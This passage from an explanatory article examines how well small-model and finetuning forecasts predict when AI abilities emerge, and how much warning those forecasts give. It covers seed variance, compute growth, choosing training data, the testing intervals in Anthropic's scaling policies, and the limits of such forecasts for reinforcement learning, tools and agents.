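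The disagreement with Baherwani and colleagues also depends on when the forecaster makes the prediction. Nobody can tell before training, from the seed alone, when a run will learn the task, but partway through, a forecaster may be able to tell from a component that has already formed.

All of this evidence comes from small models and simple abilities. Howe's main models have two layers, Lavie and colleagues' have one, and Baherwani and colleagues' largest models have 410 million parameters. Dong's models have up to 1.4 billion parameters, but Dong does not forecast results on standard benchmarks. Nobody has a list of the parts needed for MMLU or for writing a working program, so forecasters have no formula or known warning sign for either.

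### A probability at each scale

If outcomes depend on the seed, a forecast should give the probability that a run at a stated scale will beat chance by a stated margin. Zhao and colleagues argue that it should also predict how well a successful run will do. Together these give the expected score:

expected score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × chance level

where *p* is the probability of success and *s* is the average score of successful runs. In the example with two sizes, the forecast for the smaller model would be *p* = 20% and *s* = 60%. The expected score of 32% would be misleading on its own, because no run scores anywhere near it.

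Grading such a forecast takes several runs. Suppose the true probability of success is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 0%. The penalty for each run is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. On a single run, the forecaster who said 0% has the lower penalty 80% of the time. Over ten runs, that forecaster has the lower total penalty only 11% of the time, when every run fails. One success gives a tie, and two or more give the forecaster who said 20% the lower total.

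Training with several seeds can also improve the forecast. If each run at a given size has a 20% chance of success, one run will probably fail, but ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one success. A developer who trains ten small models can therefore learn that a task is possible at a size where a single model would probably have stayed at chance. This works only if the test is strict enough that any of the ten models would be unlikely to pass by guessing.

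Successful runs still become rarer at smaller scales. If each run has a 5% chance of success, a developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If each run took 1% of the large model's compute, all 59 would take 59% of it. More seeds will not help if the model is below the minimum size at which any run can succeed. The chance of success can also change sharply with the training data. In Dong's experiments with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, none of 12 runs learned induction when repeated passages made up 26% or less of the training mixture, but four out of five did at 28%.

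A developer usually trains its largest model only once. A single result cannot prove a 70% forecast that the model will beat chance on a benchmark right or wrong, but the developer can make such forecasts for many benchmarks and check whether about 70% of them come true. The results won't be fully independent, since an unlucky seed could delay a component that several benchmarks need.

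## What a few-fold lead is worth in practice

The finetuning forecasts succeeded up to about two to four times ahead in compute. How much warning that gives depends on how fast developers scale up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles every 5.2 months, so a twofold lead gives about five months' warning and a fourfold lead about ten.

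| Benchmark | Longest successful lead | Months at 4× a year | Months at 5× a year | Months at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 6 | 5 | 4 |

These figures assume that the forecast is exactly right. A forecast can be off by up to 0.1 nats and still count as successful, and for the largest Llama 2 models an error of that size corresponded to a factor of 2.6 in compute. If a forecast puts the threshold at four times today's compute, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10 times. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is 3 to 17 months away.

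Better training methods shorten the wait. Epoch AI estimates that software improvements cut the compute needed sixfold each year, which would reduce a fourfold lead to about five months, although some of those improvements also move the threshold. Compute growth might also slow, which would lengthen the wait. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects runs to reach an economic limit of around nine months in about 2027. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold and a fourfold lead would last 13 months, but developers could make up the difference with more chips.

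However, companies scale up in jumps. A developer that follows the trend and trains one flagship model a year uses about five times as much compute for each model as for the last, which is slightly more than the longest successful lead. Some jumps are bigger, and in the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Llama-3-70B took about 7.5 times as much compute as Llama-2-70B, even though both have 70 billion parameters. A forecast from one finished flagship may therefore not extend to the next.

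The developer can get around this by forecasting from the new model's own checkpoints. A quarter of the way through a run, the model has used a quarter of its compute, so a forecast with a fourfold lead reaches just to the end of the run. In a six-month run, this leaves four and a half months to prepare or stop. But by then the developer has paid for the hardware, and the forecast has to account for the checkpoints not yet having had the usual reduction in learning rate.

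### Choosing training data

Some training text improves a skill only in large models, so comparing datasets by training on them takes a lot of compute. Snell and colleagues used MMLU and the two OpenLLaMA series to test whether the emergence law could reduce the compute needed. The V1 models were trained on RedPajama, and the V2 models on a mixture of RedPajama, RefinedWeb (another web collection) and StarCoder (a collection of computer code). For each series, the researchers finetuned six checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and forecast the few-shot threshold, measuring loss on the same held-out pages from C4.

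| Series | Forecast (nats) | True threshold (nats) | 90% interval, sampling | 90% interval, bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 2.254 | 2.226 | 2.207–2.261 | 2.183–2.250 |
| V2 | 2.311 | 2.318 | 2.264–2.320 | 2.249–2.311 |

The law correctly predicted that V2 would emerge first, at the higher loss. The two sampling intervals don't overlap and the bootstrap intervals overlap only slightly, so the method also gave reasonable confidence in the order.

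This is one correct ranking of two datasets, which guessing would get right half the time. The true thresholds are only 0.092 nats apart, so two forecasts could each meet the 0.1-nat standard and still put the datasets in the wrong order. The actual errors were much smaller, at 0.028 and 0.007 nats.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the training text. Snell and colleagues mention in an appendix that V2 has a different tokenizer, which by itself changes the loss per token. If V2's tokens were about 4% longer on C4, the two series could have the same threshold per character and still differ by this much per token.

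Even if the gap is real, a developer wants to know which dataset lets models reach their threshold with less compute. A higher threshold in nats helps only if the V2 models need no more compute than the V1 models to reach a given C4 loss, and models trained on text unlike C4 might need more. The developer would have to convert each threshold into compute using that series' own scaling law.

The compute savings are also modest. Testing each dataset required pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, followed by 78 short finetuning runs. A fourfold lead cuts that pretraining compute by at most three quarters, and a twofold lead by at most half.

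Developers who only want to rank datasets may be able to do it with less compute. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used models from DataDecide, which trained the same range of model sizes on each of 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion. They call the share of pairs that match decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

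They did this first with each benchmark's usual score, then with bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
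| ARC-Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |

On GSM8K and MATH, the small models' usual scores were no better than chance for choosing data. Bits per byte helped most on tasks that small models cannot do at all, which is the situation the emergence law is meant for. The range is also much longer. The larger models took about 44 times as much compute as the smaller ones, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

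But ranking datasets is easier than locating a threshold, and decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same measure. The 90% on MATH therefore means that the small models' loss on the solutions predicted the large models' loss on them. It does not show that models trained on the winning dataset will be the first to solve the problems.

Heineman and colleagues also offer a way to check in advance whether a benchmark is worth using:

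signal-to-noise ratio = [(best score − worst score) / average score] / [standard deviation of the last few checkpoints / their average score]

The ratio compares the differences between models trained on different data with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. Across benchmarks, it had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. A small benchmark can have a high ratio. Using only the 16 best of MMLU's 57 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

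They trained 20 further models to compare this noise with the effect of random starting weights and data order. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Developers can therefore use the checkpoints of a single run to estimate ordinary variation between seeds, without training more models. This estimate could still miss the variation on a task where some runs learn the skill and others never do, because a run that never learns it may have very steady scores.

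Comparing losses on the answers is the better first step for choosing data, since it needs no finetuning and worked over a longer range. The emergence law is worth the extra finetuning when the developer has to know whether a planned model will cross a threshold, which they can't learn from a ranking of datasets by loss.

### Warning of dangerous abilities

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from finetuning and tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were additional compute. Anthropic said that higher levels of risk might call for tests at every twofold rise.

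The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests should give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the warning level is *W*, the danger level is 6*W*. In the worst case, the company tests a model just below *W* and finds nothing, so the next test comes just below 4*W*. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before the danger level, or three months if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and less if better methods make it grow faster. Testing at every twofold rise would leave a factor of 3.

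Setting such a buffer requires forecasting how far a warning sign precedes the danger, and that forecast has to reach further than any of the successful finetuning forecasts. Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In an October 2024 review, it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

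Its policies have since moved away from fixed compute intervals:

| Version | When Anthropic assesses its models | Forecasts required |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | Internal, non-binding, before each training run |
| May 2025 | After 4× in effective compute or 6 months of better finetuning and prompting | Informal, up to the next round of tests |
| July 2026 | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, plus analyses of significantly more capable models | No small-model forecast in the rules for risk reports |

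Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described forecasting future test results as an open research question and aimed to improve the forecasts until they could support judgments about risk. The 2026 version, in force as of December, does not set a compute interval for risk reports. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they become 2.2 times as large in six months, the longest gap between reports, so that gap is about as long as a twofold lead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

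Forecasts from smaller models could give earlier warning than tests, which can only detect abilities a model already has. The 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, after which the company needed security and misuse protections before continuing. Several months' notice would let it start on these earlier, or train a smaller next model. Models also tend to beat chance before they become competent. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% over a 13-fold increase in compute, an increase that would now take about 19 months. A forecast of the first above-chance score might therefore give more time than the lead alone suggests. This extra time is unreliable for misuse, though, because an attacker who can check the results may need only one success in many attempts.

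A lead of a few months is too short for many important decisions. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Over that time, the largest training runs would grow roughly 30-fold, so a company deciding whether to build one would need a forecast with far more than a fourfold lead. New laws can also take about two years. Snell and colleagues suggest that high-stakes settings may require a thousandfold lead, which would give more than four years.

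The emergence law may also forecast the wrong threshold for misuse. It uses finetuned models to predict when a prompted model will succeed, but a criminal who steals a model can finetune it. Anthropic's 2023 policy accounted for this by counting an ability as present if further training costing less than 1% of the original could bring it out. Under that rule, a small model that can do a dangerous task after such finetuning already counts as dangerous, so there is no need to predict when a larger model will do the task from a five-example prompt. A forecaster would do better to predict the next model's finetuned score, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest for specialist models.

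Either approach needs finetuning examples. The law works best with at least a few hundred, and a collection of several hundred worked solutions to a weapons problem would be dangerous in itself. Developers would probably have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills, which adds uncertainty, because a forecast for those tasks may not hold for the weapons problem.

Given these errors, it makes sense to test sooner and more often when a threshold is forecast to be near, but it is risky to skip a test because the threshold is forecast to be far away. Most of the law's failed fits produced wrong forecasts with high confidence, and missing a danger would usually do more harm than an unnecessary month of testing.

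### Reinforcement learning, tools and agents

The finetuning forecasts are for pretrained models under few-shot prompting. People now mostly use models that have also been trained with reinforcement learning, reason at length before answering and can call other programs. Each of these differences can change the point at which models first beat chance, even if pretraining stays the same.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the slower rate, the ten months gained from a fourfold lead amount to about 5 points. The comparison is rough, because the index averages many benchmarks and companies may have put less effort into models without reasoning. But it suggests that changes after pretraining can raise scores by more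 than the progress otherwise expected over the whole period a forecast covers.

One way to allow for this is to express the gain from later training as a multiplier:

threshold after reinforcement learning = threshold of the pretrained model / *m*

Here *m* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to match the improvement from reinforcement learning. If the pretrained threshold is four times today's compute and *m* is 4, today's model could already do the task after reinforcement learning. A developer can estimate *m* on tasks where models already beat chance, but it probably differs a lot between tasks, and nobody can measure it directly on a task where every model fails.

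Small differences between pretrained models may also matter more than their benchmark scores suggest. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning can only reward a model on problems it solves at least once. With 64 attempts per problem in training, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would solve only 0.6% of problems at least once, while one that succeeds once in 100 tries would solve 47%. On a benchmark of 40 problems with one attempt each, both models would most likely score zero, but the second would have far more successes to learn from in training. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, therefore seems a more natural starting point than few-shot accuracy for forecasting the results of reinforcement learning. Even the pass rate could be misleading if the developer also rewards partial progress.

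Tools can remove a threshold. A model that can use a calculator does not need to add three-digit numbers itself, so its score depends on whether it can recognise a sum and pass it to the calculator correctly. A forecast based on the model's own arithmetic would predict success later than it happens.

The emergence law could in principle apply to models that have gone through reinforcement learning, if the small and large models were trained the same way. The forecaster would finetune several small reinforcement-trained models and fit the law as before. But if the amount of reinforcement learning varies, pretraining loss alone is not an adequate measure of scale. The law would then need a second measure, and fitting it would take many more runs. Repeating the MMLU experiment at four levels of reinforcement learning would take 312 finetuning runs instead of 78.

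AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are even harder to forecast. Finetuning may not bring out the mix of skills that a small agent needs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, even the leading language models could not forecast the jumps in a single agent's score.

Some of the abilities that concern developers most may have no chance level to beat. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed in a way that automation could plausibly explain. Neither condition is a score on a fixed set of questions, and no one could collect a few hundred examples of either for finetuning. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence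 was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.
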